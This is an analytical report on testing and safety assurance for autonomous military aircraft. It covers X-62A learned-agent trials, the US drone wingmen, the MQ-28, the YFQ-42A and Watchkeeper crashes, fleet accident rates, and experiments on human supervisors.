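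For the hypothetical jet, testers could draw a virtual boundary 20 kilometres inside the edge of an empty sea range. If the planner flew the jet straight across it, the testers would have about a minute to take over and still have room to turn. They could then record the breach without endangering anyone. If the planner did well, they could move the virtual boundary closer to the real one.

Few programmes can afford enough flights to measure rare failures. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), a study that used small quadcopters, calls real flights "demonstrations of feasibility, not statistics". The study reports each real flight individually and never combines real and simulated flights in a success rate. Announcements about combat aircraft rarely give enough detail for a reader to list the real flights individually and keep them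 separate from simulated ones.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The best-known surrogate is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. Its flight controls can imitate those of other aircraft. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, learned agents (trained programs that choose manoeuvres) flew it in mock dogfights. The agents went from flying simulated F-16s to flying a real one in less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

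The first series took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights, split between DARPA's programme and the Air Force Research Laboratory's. The agents flew only against simulated opponents and kept the jet inside real airspace boundaries. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes and fly an updated agent within hours of the previous one.

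DARPA's programme included 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In the final month, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they were on a collision course, they would have covered the gap in just over a second. A safety pilot could hardly have reacted in that time, so planning and automatic safeguards had to keep the jets apart.

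Those safeguards, called "safety trips", date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* says they cover the permitted flight conditions, collisions with the ground or other aircraft, and the use of weapons. Like the runtime monitors in the previous section, they let engineers change the learned software without assuring it again after each change. But the X-62A's pilots could also disengage the agent, and an uncrewed jet has no one aboard to do so.

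Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. A speaker in DARPA's video, quoted by TWZ, said there were no violations of the training rules, which set safety and ethical norms for mock combat. However, neither article reports how often the automatic trips intervened, which would show how often the agents approached a limit.

Engineers also reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the trials, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average. The final version therefore made far fewer than the 21 flights. Even if a single version had made all 21 without breaking the rules, that would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it would break them on no more than about 13 per cent of flights.

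The Washington Times (2024) reported that neither the Air Force laboratory nor DARPA said who won the dogfights. An earlier agent had beaten a human pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but it had not been trained to follow the safety rules. A co-founder of Shield AI, one of the developers, told TWZ that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of engagements, but the article does not specify how many engagements there were, who the opponents were or whether any took place in real aircraft.

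The dogfights support the claim that AI of this kind can be used safely in aerospace under these precautions. Kohler's account for the Air Force makes a broader claim, describing them as proof that such AI can be used safely in aerospace. At the time, the school's commandant said there was no civil or military pathway to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. The trips and safety pilots allowed the trials to go ahead without one.

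### From simulated threats to a real sensor

In May 2024, the X-62A carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, while its agents responded to a simulated threat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to FlightGlobal. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, reported that the aircraft still did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, or missions other than air combat.

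The team addressed the first of these gaps in April 2026, the date given in El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. An infrared sensor under the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet, and a learned agent used the readings to fly into position for an intercept. Earlier tests had typically used simulated sensor data, which lacks the noise and ambiguity of real readings, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

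Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights and says the AI can work "effectively and reliably", but it does not give the number of attempts. Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 would be too few to rule out a failure rate of about one in ten. The company also does not say whether the target, a T-38, tried to escape, so the result may not apply to an opponent that does.

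Other recent work on the X-62A has tested safeguards and defensive manoeuvres. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of flights with a filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. A human pilot flew, sometimes deliberately pushing against the safety limits, and the filter completed all 14 test points. Trying to break a safeguard gives better evidence about it than an uneventful flight, but a learned planner may push against the limits in ways that no pilot would try. In February, The Aviationist (2026) reported tests of missile-evasion software, again with pilots aboard who could disengage it.

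### Uncrewed flights in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme

The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A have no safety pilot. Both began ground tests in spring 2025 and flew later that year, according to Air Force Times. The X-62A trials helped prepare for this programme, but it is unclear from public accounts how much of the two drones' software is learned, so results from the X-62A's agents may be a poor guide to how these aircraft behave.

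On one flight, the YFQ-42A used mission autonomy software from Collins Aerospace. A person at a ground console switched on the autonomy mode and sent mission-level commands for more than four hours, according to Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. The software turned these commands into instructions for the flight controls. General Atomics, which makes the drone, said it followed the commands accurately. The company gave the flight time but no count of commands or errors.

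In October 2026, a pilot directed the YFQ-44A from an F-22, which added a second aircraft to the trial and gave the supervisor more to do. The pilot issued directives, and the YFQ-44A's software chose the manoeuvres. The Air Force plans to use the data for further software integration and testing, ExecutiveGov reports. To assess the software, officials would need to know how many directives it misinterpreted and how quickly it responded, but neither ExecutiveGov nor Stassis gives those figures. Workload experiments would be needed to test whether a pilot could supervise the drone during a real fight.

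Both drones have also fired missiles. The YFQ-44A struck a simulated target beyond line of sight in July 2026. In November, the YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, from its internal weapons bay at a digital target rather than a real aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*).

The launch showed that a missile could leave the bay in flight, which matters because a missile that separates badly can strike the aircraft. However, in the statements Rogoway quotes, the Air Force does not explain who or what chose the moment of release, or give measurements of how precisely the drone had carried out commands on its earlier flights with inert weapons. Because the target was digital, the launch also provides no evidence that the drone can find or recognise a real one.

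In early December, the programme moved on to Emerald Flag, a large exercise with crewed fighters. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida to take part, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. They think crewed chase planes must have accompanied the drones, although the Air Force gave no details. The journey also tested range and planning, because neither type can refuel in flight.

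The exercise is meant to have the drones attack alongside older and newer crewed fighters. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit wants to find out whether two things work: the radio and the button a pilot presses to designate a target. He also hopes crews will learn to trust the drones. People would designate the targets, and the drones' software would work out how to respond. The Air Force had published no results by 3 December. Trust would be worth measuring alongside reliability, because crews may come to trust a drone after a few good flights, which provide little evidence about its failure rate.

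The Air Force had ordered both types into production in June, before the F-22 flight, the missile launches and Emerald Flag. It wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. The later trials can still change the software, operating limits or tactics, but they came too late to inform the first decision to buy. The programme has also had failures, including the crash of a YFQ-42A.

### Evidence when the mission software changes

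The Air Force wants to be able to change a drone's mission software without depending on the company that built the drone. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned design for connecting mission software to the aircraft. In principle, any supplier can write mission software that sends commands through the common interface to the aircraft's own flight software, which carries them out.

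The Air Force announced that it had integrated outside software into both the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase, said this proves that the service is "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". According to the companies' statements in Air Force Times, the YFQ-42A had flown with the Collins software. Anduril had yet to fly the YFQ-44A with Shield AI's, so the Air Force was using "integrated" to include software that had not yet been flown on the drone.

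A common interface makes software easier to connect, but two aircraft can respond differently to the same command. An aircraft limited to a 45-degree bank, for example, needs 8.4 kilometres to turn away instead of 5. It could correctly carry out a valid command from the invented jet's planner and still cross the boundary.

A simulation study, *BVR Sim* (2026), measured a similar effect. Researchers trained an agent to fight in a simulated F-16, then tested it without retraining on four other aircraft, in 960 engagements each. The agent issued high-level commands, which a separate controller turned into aircraft movements.

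| Aircraft | Wins with a controller tuned to that aircraft | Wins with the F-16's controller settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| Average of all four unfamiliar aircraft | 45.5% | 13.2% |

Tuning the controller greatly improved the agent's win rate, which is encouraging for A-GRA because the aircraft's manufacturer can do that work. But even with tuning, the agent won almost four times as often in the F-22 as in the F/A-18. Testers who had seen only one result would have badly misjudged how the agent would perform in the other aircraft. The study counted wins, so it does not show whether safe behaviour transfers any better between aircraft.

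For the invented jet, the evidence that survives a change depends on which part is new:

| Evidence | New mission software, same aircraft | Same mission software, new aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Development records for the flight controls | Still apply | The new aircraft needs its own |
| Tests of a boundary monitor built into the aircraft | Still apply if they covered every command the interface allows | Repeat, because the turning distance may differ |
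| Tests of the planner's routes | Repeat | Repeat with the new aircraft's turning performance and delays |
| Measured breach rate | Restart the count | Restart the count |

A-GRA could help assurance most by letting a force keep the same boundary monitor when it changes software supplier. Besides defining message formats, the interface would also have to require each manufacturer to state how tightly its aircraft can turn and how quickly the aircraft responds, and each software supplier to state what its planner assumes. Engineers could then reject incompatible aircraft and software before flight.

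Retesting could still become a lot of work. Two aircraft types, three software suppliers and monthly updates would produce 72 combinations a year. No force could fly each one for long, so officials would have to rely mainly on simulation, the monitor and arguments about what had changed. They could reduce the number by approving fewer updates, but they would lose some of the speed that A-GRA is meant to provide.

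### Australia's MQ-28

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed for the Royal Australian Air Force, is the closest foreign counterpart to the two US drones. In December 2025, an MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile. A crewed F/A-18F fighter tracked the target and shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot.

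This trial tested more of the sequence than the YFQ-42A's launch at a digital target, because the missile had to find and hit a real one. The division of work was also clearer, with a person approving the attack and software positioning the drone. But the target's track came from a crewed fighter, so the trial provided little evidence about the MQ-28's own ability to find targets. A single success is also very weak evidence of reliability, because at 95 per cent confidence it rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

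In 2026, the MQ-28 took part in Valiant Shield, a large Pacific exercise, months before the US drones left for Emerald Flag. It flew with an F-15EX fighter and was part of a trial of rearming and refuelling at a forward base (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*). The US Experimental Operations Unit was involved, although the MQ-28 is not part of the American programme. The unit can apply what it learned about procedures and ground handling to the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, but it would need separate evidence that their software is safe.

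## Accident investigations and fleet records

A successful trial is evidence that an aircraft can carry out a task. If the aircraft crashes, finding the cause can show which assumption behind its approval was wrong, and others can learn from the crash if investigators publish enough about it.

### The YFQ-42A crash of April 2026

At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A took off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert and crashed shortly afterwards. The crash injured nobody but destroyed the aircraft. In General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), a spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". That seems fair about protecting people, but whatever was supposed to protect the aircraft failed.

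General Atomics and the Air Force jointly investigated the YFQ-42A crash. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026) attributes it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the change. Test flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

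In June, the company's president, David Alexander, gave more detail in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026). The fault lay in a new, high-performance autopilot the company had developed for this prototype using a method called non-linear inversion. This kind of autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from the required motion to the control movements that should produce it. The method suits a fighter that manoeuvres hard at many speeds, but any error in the model directly affects the commands.

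The invented jet can illustrate how much a wrong centre of gravity matters. Suppose 50,000 newtons of lift act 10 centimetres behind the jet's true centre of gravity, but the autopilot calculates the distance as 20 centimetres. Lift behind the centre of gravity pushes the nose down, so the autopilot uses the tail to push it up by the same amount:

- Push needed: 50,000 × 0.1 = 5,000 newton-metres
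- Push applied: 50,000 × 0.2 = 10,000 newton-metres

The surplus of 5,000 newton-metres raises the nose. If the jet's resistance to pitching (its moment of inertia) is 20,000 kilogram-metres squared, then without correction the nose rises about 7 degrees after one second and 29 degrees after two. Feedback from the jet's motion sensors would normally correct this, but just after take-off the jet has little height in which to recover. Neither General Atomics nor the Air Force has said whether the YFQ-42A pitched up, pitched down or did something else.

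Alexander said the new autopilot had made about 43 flights, whereas the company's standard one had flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours. Even 43 flights without a crash would have ruled out only crash rates above about 7 per cent per flight, with 95 per cent confidence. The standard autopilot's record could not lower that limit, because it came from different software.

### A fault in flight autonomy

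According to *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026), the autopilot is part of the YFQ-42A's flight autonomy, not its mission autonomy. No public finding blames a learned component, and inversion autopilots usually run on hand-written equations. The crash is therefore poor evidence that learned pilots are dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are safe either, since the reported fault would have mattered whatever was choosing the route.

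This case shows how much mission software depends on the autopilot beneath it. Novelly's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026) reports that when the Air Force ordered both drone wingmen into production, it also chose six other companies to compete to develop autonomy software. A company could write excellent mission software and still lose the aircraft to a faulty autopilot. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes a four-hour trial of Collins software in February. If the same autopilot was flying the aircraft then, the trial gave no public sign of the problem.

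The missile launch that Defense News reported in December is modest evidence that the corrected software works. An AIM-120 weighs roughly 160 kilograms, so releasing one from the internal bay suddenly changes the aircraft's weight and probably its balance. No account of the launch mentions a loss of control, but a single release tests only one combination of fuel and weapons.

### What might have caught the error

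The public explanation identifies the calculation that went wrong but does not explain why it did. The autopilot might have received a bad fuel reading or an incorrect loading record, or its own formula might have been wrong. Each would need a different remedy. The company and the Air Force have also not published what the operator saw, whether the autopilot had flown with that load before, which tests it had passed, or how the new software was tested.

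The checks in this table are therefore inferences about what could have exposed the error, not findings about what the programme neglected.

| Earlier check | How it might have exposed the error | Why it might have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing the loaded aircraft | The scales would disagree with the autopilot's figures | The error might appear only in flight, as the tanks drain |
| Hazard analysis of the autopilot's inputs | "The autopilot uses the wrong weight" would lead to a requirement for an independent check | The analysts might have trusted a check that shared the same fault |
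| Simulation with deliberately wrong loads | Testers would learn how large an error the autopilot can tolerate | They might have tried only small errors |
| Comparing earlier flights with predictions | The controls would have moved more or less than the model predicted | Earlier flights might have carried loads that the autopilot calculated correctly |

Ordinary simulation would have missed the weight error if the simulator and the autopilot took the weight from the same source. The simulated aircraft would have matched the autopilot's model, so the take-off would have looked normal. A mathematical proof that assumed the correct weight would also have missed the error.

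### Accepting crashes in testing

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of the aircraft, said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", as Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* reported. On this view, a programme that flies early will lose some prototypes but find their faults sooner, before crews depend on the aircraft in combat. More analysis would also leave the force without the drones for longer.

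The argument has merit when the prototype is uncrewed and flies over empty land. Buying two types also limited the delay. In the week of the crash, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew several sorties with the YFQ-44A, which uses a different manufacturer's flight software. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that ordinary airmen flew it, not engineers or test pilots, so the Air Force kept learning about operations while General Atomics investigated the crash.

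But a crash in testing is worthwhile only if it reveals something a cheaper check could not have. Pilots and engineers have known for a century that miscalculating an aircraft's weight or balance can make take-off dangerous. If weighing the aircraft or running another simulation would have exposed the error, the programme lost a jet to learn something it could have learned on the ground. Helfrich said the team had "pushed the envelope", which would be a better defence if the flight was trying an unusual load or manoeuvre. The Air Force has not said whether it was.

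Even a test programme that accepts more crashes is likely to find only the common faults, and most of the rare ones will still reach service. An error that causes a crash once in 50 flights has an 87 per cent chance of appearing within 100 test flights, while one that causes a crash once in 10,000 flights has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing within 1,000.

The Air Force's case would be much stronger if it published which checks missed the error and how it changed them. It awarded the production contracts only four weeks after flights resumed, which left little time to build a record with the new software.

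### Watchkeeper's automatic landings

Britain has published much more about its Watchkeeper accidents. Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone that Thales builds for the British Army. It lands automatically, but a ground crew sets options and can intervene. Five crashed between 2014 and 2018. In two of those crashes, the landing software and the crew's intervention combined in a similar way with either repeated failed landings or doubts about sensors.

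A civilian crew was flying the first of these aircraft, WK031, at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. The reports by FlightGlobal and Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* give this sequence:

1. The data link dropped out four times during the flight but reconnected. With thunderstorms forecast, the operators decided to end the mission after 90 minutes.
2. The crew worried that the laser altimeter would give poor readings over the wet runway. A disagreement about height would make the aircraft abandon its approach, so they selected an override for that check.
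3. They also selected "master override", which disabled every automatic abort.
4. On final approach, the landing system registered a touchdown that had not happened. It pitched the nose down and flew the aircraft into the ground.

Lowering the nose after a real touchdown helps keep an aircraft on the runway, but the same command is disastrous in the air. The crew had turned off all the protections to prevent one kind of false alarm. Their choice is understandable, because a needless abort would have kept the aircraft flying as a storm approached, but it left no automatic abort to interrupt the landing when the software made a different mistake.

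The other aircraft, WK006, crashed at Boscombe Down on 2 November 2015. It had failed twice to land, so its two-person crew engaged master override, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). On the next approach, the aircraft hit the runway with its nose 35 degrees down. The failed landings could have been a warning that something was wrong, but engaging the override meant treating them as obstacles to landing.

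The inquiry also examined the role of an authorising officer, who approves flights. He was present but did not put on a headset, so he could not fully discuss the problem or assess the crew's plan. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) found that he had attended a required course for authorising officers but not a required briefing day, and found no evidence of further training for the role. Other drone units usually added training on the job. A safety case that relied on him as a safeguard would have needed evidence that he could hear the crew and knew when to stop them.

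Slow publication may have made the second accident harder to prevent. The government released *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* in August 2016, 22 months after the first crash and nine months after the second. People inside the programme may well have known the main findings earlier, but the two crashes were so similar that any early lessons seem not to have led to effective changes in the software, procedures or training.

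These findings apply to the monitors described in the section on runtime assurance. If the invented jet's supervisor could switch off the boundary monitor because of a suspect position reading, the same switch should not disable the traffic monitor. Designers could require a separate override for each monitor and show the supervisor which monitors are still active. They could also require at least two independent signs of touchdown, such as height and load on the wheels, before the software lowers the nose.

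The loss of WK042 on 3 February 2017, during a test of de-icing equipment, involved a different failure. Ice in the pitot head, a probe that senses the pressure of oncoming air, disrupted the flight-control system, Janes reports. The inquiry panel concluded that the aircraft stalled because the system was using inaccurate airspeed data, according to findings quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762*.

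A second Watchkeeper crashed seven weeks later after flying from the same airport. When the two reports came out in April 2019, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". He also said they had used too little simulation and data and had given crews a disproportionately complex system to fly. His criticism fits the master override, because a crew had to understand its consequences in the last minutes of a difficult flight.

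### Accident rates for a large fleet

Investigations explain individual accidents, and fleet records show how often accidents happen. The US services put an accident in Class A, the most serious category, if it causes a death or permanent total disability, destroys a larger aircraft, or does damage above a cost threshold. That threshold rose from $2 million to $2.5 million in October 2019. Losses to enemy fire do not count, so the accident rate excludes the Reapers that Houthi forces shot down over Yemen.

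Craig Whitlock of the Washington Post published a comparison in 2014, covering roughly the previous five years:

| US Air Force aircraft | Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| MQ-1 Predator | About 4.8 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | About 3.2 |
| F-16 | About 2.0 |
| F-15 | About 1.5 |

These figures are more than a decade old, so they are more useful for understanding how such rates behave than for judging the Reaper's safety today. Such rates can change quickly. Whitlock later reported that the Reaper's rate more than doubled in 2015, when several aircraft lost electrical power because of faulty starter-generators. An official could not judge from that problem whether a learned route planner was safe.

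The accident data also put aircraft that fly in different ways under one label. According to NASA's *Crash Course*, US Air Force leaders chose the term "remotely piloted aircraft" in 2010 for both remotely controlled drones and those that fly themselves, to emphasise that people are always involved. The term may have reassured civil regulators, but an accident rate for all these aircraft can combine a pilot's heavy landing with a computer's mistaken touchdown.

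Automating the flying would prevent some accidents of the first kind and cause some of the second. Engine and electrical failures might stay the same, or become more serious if the software handled them worse than a pilot would. To apply the Reaper's accident rate to a drone wingman, an official would need to sort the Reaper's accidents by cause, then judge which causes the new aircraft shares.

Flight length also distorts the comparison. General Atomics' figures for its standard autopilot work out at about 13 hours per flight. If the Reaper's 3.2 accidents per 100,000 hours came from flights of that length, it had about 42 accidents per 100,000 flights. A jet with the same risk per flight but 90-minute flights would have about 28 accidents per 100,000 hours, nearly nine times the Reaper's rate. Risk per flight is probably the better comparison for accidents during take-off and landing, and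 risk per hour for failures that can happen at any time.

### Accidents and near misses missing from the records

A new fleet has too few accidents to give a precise rate. If a force lost two drone wingmen in 50,000 flight hours, its measured rate would be 4 per 100,000 hours. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 14, a range that runs from much safer than an old F-16 to far more dangerous than a Predator. If engineers changed the flight software after each loss, that range would describe a mixture of versions, perhaps none of them still in use.

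Accident definitions also exclude some losses. The Register valued a Watchkeeper at £1 million, or about $1.5 million at the time. Under US rules, losing a drone of that size and price would not have been a Class A accident unless it also caused a serious enough injury or enough other damage. A force that buys cheaper aircraft could therefore lose more aircraft and still report a lower rate of Class A accidents.

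Other evidence is secret. The US Air Force keeps witness statements and deliberations from its safety investigations confidential, partly so that people will speak freely, and publishes reports from separate accident investigations. This is sensible if the full findings reach everyone who designs, tests and flies similar aircraft. But outside researchers cannot check the lessons, and a rival manufacturer may unknowingly repeat a mistake. Short public entries can also omit important details. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* attributes the 2018 Watchkeeper crash to a loss of control after a manual override during an automatic go-around, but does not explain why the crew intervened.

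Near misses could provide much more data if forces recorded them. Suppose a fleet of 400 of the invented jets flies 120,000 hours a year, and the planner produces a crossing route once per 1,000 hours, as its requirement allows. The monitor would have to stop about 120 bad routes a year, while the fleet would average only about one breach a year at its permitted limit. Engineers could use those 120 events to learn which corridors, winds and software versions cause bad routes, without waiting for an accident.

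They could do this only if the jet logged every intervention and someone read the logs. A supervisor might not report a short turn that ended safely, or even notice it. Some errors would also prompt no intervention. If an autopilot slightly miscalculated the aircraft's weight on ten flights but still controlled the aircraft, those flights would count as ten successes unless an engineer compared the calculated weight with the real one.

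## Studies of the people who supervise the aircraft

A supervisor who overlooks a short, harmless turn may also overlook a dangerous one. A safety case that counts the supervisor as a safeguard needs evidence of how often that person would step in correctly and in time, as it would for a runtime monitor.

For the supervisor to keep the invented jet inside its airspace, all of these things have to go right:

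1. The data link carries the jet's position and route to the console.
2. The display shows that the route crosses the boundary.
3. The supervisor notices.
4. The supervisor understands what is wrong.
5. The supervisor decides to order a turn.
6. The supervisor sends the right command to the right jet.
7. The command arrives while the jet still has room to turn.

If each of the seven steps works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all seven work together about 93 per cent of the time. The planner may order a crossing route once per 1,000 flight hours. Without a monitor, the supervisor would let through about one breach per 15,000 hours, nearly seven times the limit.

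Recent trials have shown that the link can work over long distances. European Security & Defence's *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) describes an F-35 pilot on the ground using low-orbit satellites to command an airborne MQ-20, a stand-in for a drone wingman. A safety case would also need data on how often such a link drops out and how long commands take to arrive.

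### Twenty-five seconds for people and links

Suppose the jet is 10 kilometres from the boundary and flying straight at it at 250 metres per second.

- Time to the boundary: 10,000 ÷ 250 = 40 seconds
- Distance the turn needs: about 3,700 metres
- Time left before the turn must begin: (10,000 − 3,700) ÷ 250 ≈ 25 seconds

The human and technical delays together have to fit into those 25 seconds. The times below are assumptions, chosen to match the 15-second response that the hazard analysis required of the supervisor.

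| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The link carries the jet's data to the console | 1 second |
| The console detects the problem and sounds an alarm | 2 seconds |
| The supervisor notices the alarm | 4 seconds |
| The supervisor works out what is wrong | 6 seconds |
| The supervisor decides what to do | 2 seconds |
| The supervisor enters the command | 3 seconds |
| The link carries the command to the jet | 1 second |
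| The jet banks | 1 second |
| Total | 20 seconds |

In still air, this leaves 5 seconds to spare. With a 40 metre-per-second tailwind and the full position error, the jet needs 5 kilometres to turn, including the one second for banking, and covers the other 5 kilometres in about 17 seconds. The remaining steps take 19 seconds, so the command arrives too late. The hazard analysis put the alarm at 9.3 kilometres because it allowed only for the supervisor's 15 seconds. With the link and display delays, the jet has to be about 10.5 kilometres away when the process starts.

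Short dropouts can also use up the time. A 9-second dropout is just too short to trigger the jet's lost-link procedure, but with a 20-second response the total delay is 29 seconds, which is too long even in still air.

A supervisor who can handle an emergency with one jet may be unable to handle two at once. If the same crosswind pushes two jets towards the boundary at the same time, and the supervisor spends 15 seconds on each, the second jet gets its command after more than 30 seconds.

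### Experiments with several drones

The number of drones one person can supervise depends heavily on what the person has to do. In 2016, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concluded that one experienced operator could efficiently monitor the health of up to 15 drones. Because health monitoring is only part of a mission, the researchers ran a second study in which ten experienced operators also managed missions and payloads. *GURU* (2026) cites later field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of various types, but measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Completing a task with 100 robots is therefore poor evidence that the supervisor would have had attention to spare for an emergency.

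Aircraft may also be harder to watch than ground vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored a ground vehicle and an aerial drone for hazards. With the drone, they reported higher workload and had poorer situational awareness.

Cockpit experiments more closely resemble the job of directing drone wingmen. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) put five military helicopter pilots in an attack-helicopter simulator. The pilots used touchscreens to give 44 tasks to a group of drones that grew to seven. From time to time, they were told to look at a particular drone, and cameras measured how long their eyes took to find it.

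The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three and 0.67 with seven. The researchers concluded that pilots lost track of the drones' positions once they had more than two, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the pilots did not have to fly the helicopter at the same time. Pilots sometimes looked first at the wrong drone, often the one they had dealt with most recently. These mistakes are more informative than the median times, because a fraction of a second hardly matters in a 25-second budget, while sending the turn command to the wrong jet could use up all of it.

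The best measurements of response time come from France. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew flew a 15-minute low-level route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, a tone and a yellow flash announced a proposal from a drone. The crew member saw a target, a reference point and a sentence describing their relative positions, and had up to 10 seconds to judge whether the sentence was correct.

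On the first flight, responses took 7.5 to 7.9 seconds on average, and about half of the answers were wrong. Half of the sentences were true, so the aircrew did no better than guessing. They also received an alert for every decision, so their response times leave out most of the delay in noticing a problem.

This task differs from spotting a bad route, so a force should not apply the study's error rate directly to the invented jet. But the study does show that a quick answer can be useless. If supervisors responded to every crossing route in time but misjudged half of them, the jet would breach its airspace once per 2,000 hours.

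Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested what happens when drones give bad advice. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four drone wingmen from an F-16 simulator. In each of four missions of up to 15 minutes, they had to tell real air-defence radars from decoys. A tablet in the cockpit showed the drones' combined confidence that each signal was a real target, and a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack.

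Participants identified targets significantly less accurately in missions where the recommendations were mostly wrong. They could check the score against each drone's sensor readings, but having that option did not fully prevent the drop in accuracy. The extra task of avoiding hostile boats had little measurable effect. Scielzo and Lin suspect that this task was not demanding enough, so the result is weak evidence that busy pilots can cope.

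### How far the volunteers resemble combat crews

The French aircrew were about 24 years old on average, while Scielzo and Lin's pilots averaged 50. Neither group is representative of the people who will direct drone wingmen, though both have more relevant experience than the students who often take part in psychology experiments. The groups are also small. If one pilot in ten had a dangerous habit, there would be a 23 per cent chance that none of the 14 pilots in the F-16 simulator had it.

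Simulators leave out physical danger, hard manoeuvres and much of the fatigue of a real mission. They may also lack the equipment under study. In December 2025, the Air Force Research Laboratory still had to add drone-wingman models and controls to its linked F-22 and F-16 simulators, although its *Fight's On!* (2025) had already described an experiment in which pilots chose among four drones during two 45-minute missions. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures of how people work with autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

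Live flights are more realistic but harder to control. Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* reports that F-16C and F-15E pilots each directed two XQ-58A drones during a training event in Florida. The event demonstrated that pilots can direct the drones, but measuring how often they miss a fault would require many similar missions, some with faults deliberately introduced. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) instead uses existing records of real test flights in a small two-seat aircraft to trace how trust in its autopilot developed. Those flights involved real risk, but their purpose was to develop the autopilot, not to compare supervisors.

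Most experiments also present problems far more often than a supervisor would meet them in service. The French aircrew had to make a decision every 90 seconds. If the invented planner produced bad routes at the maximum rate permitted, someone who supervised one jet for 500 hours a year would see a bad route about once every two years.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A programme could test supervisors with 59 bad routes in a row and, if they caught every one, claim with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 95 per cent. But because supervisors would come to expect bad routes during the test, the result would not show how many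 they catch when bad routes are rare.

### Trusting the drones too much or too little

A supervisor should rely on a drone about as much as its performance justifies. A supervisor who relies on it too much will accept bad routes. One who relies on it too little may check good routes so often that other work suffers, or switch off needed protections, as the Watchkeeper crews did.

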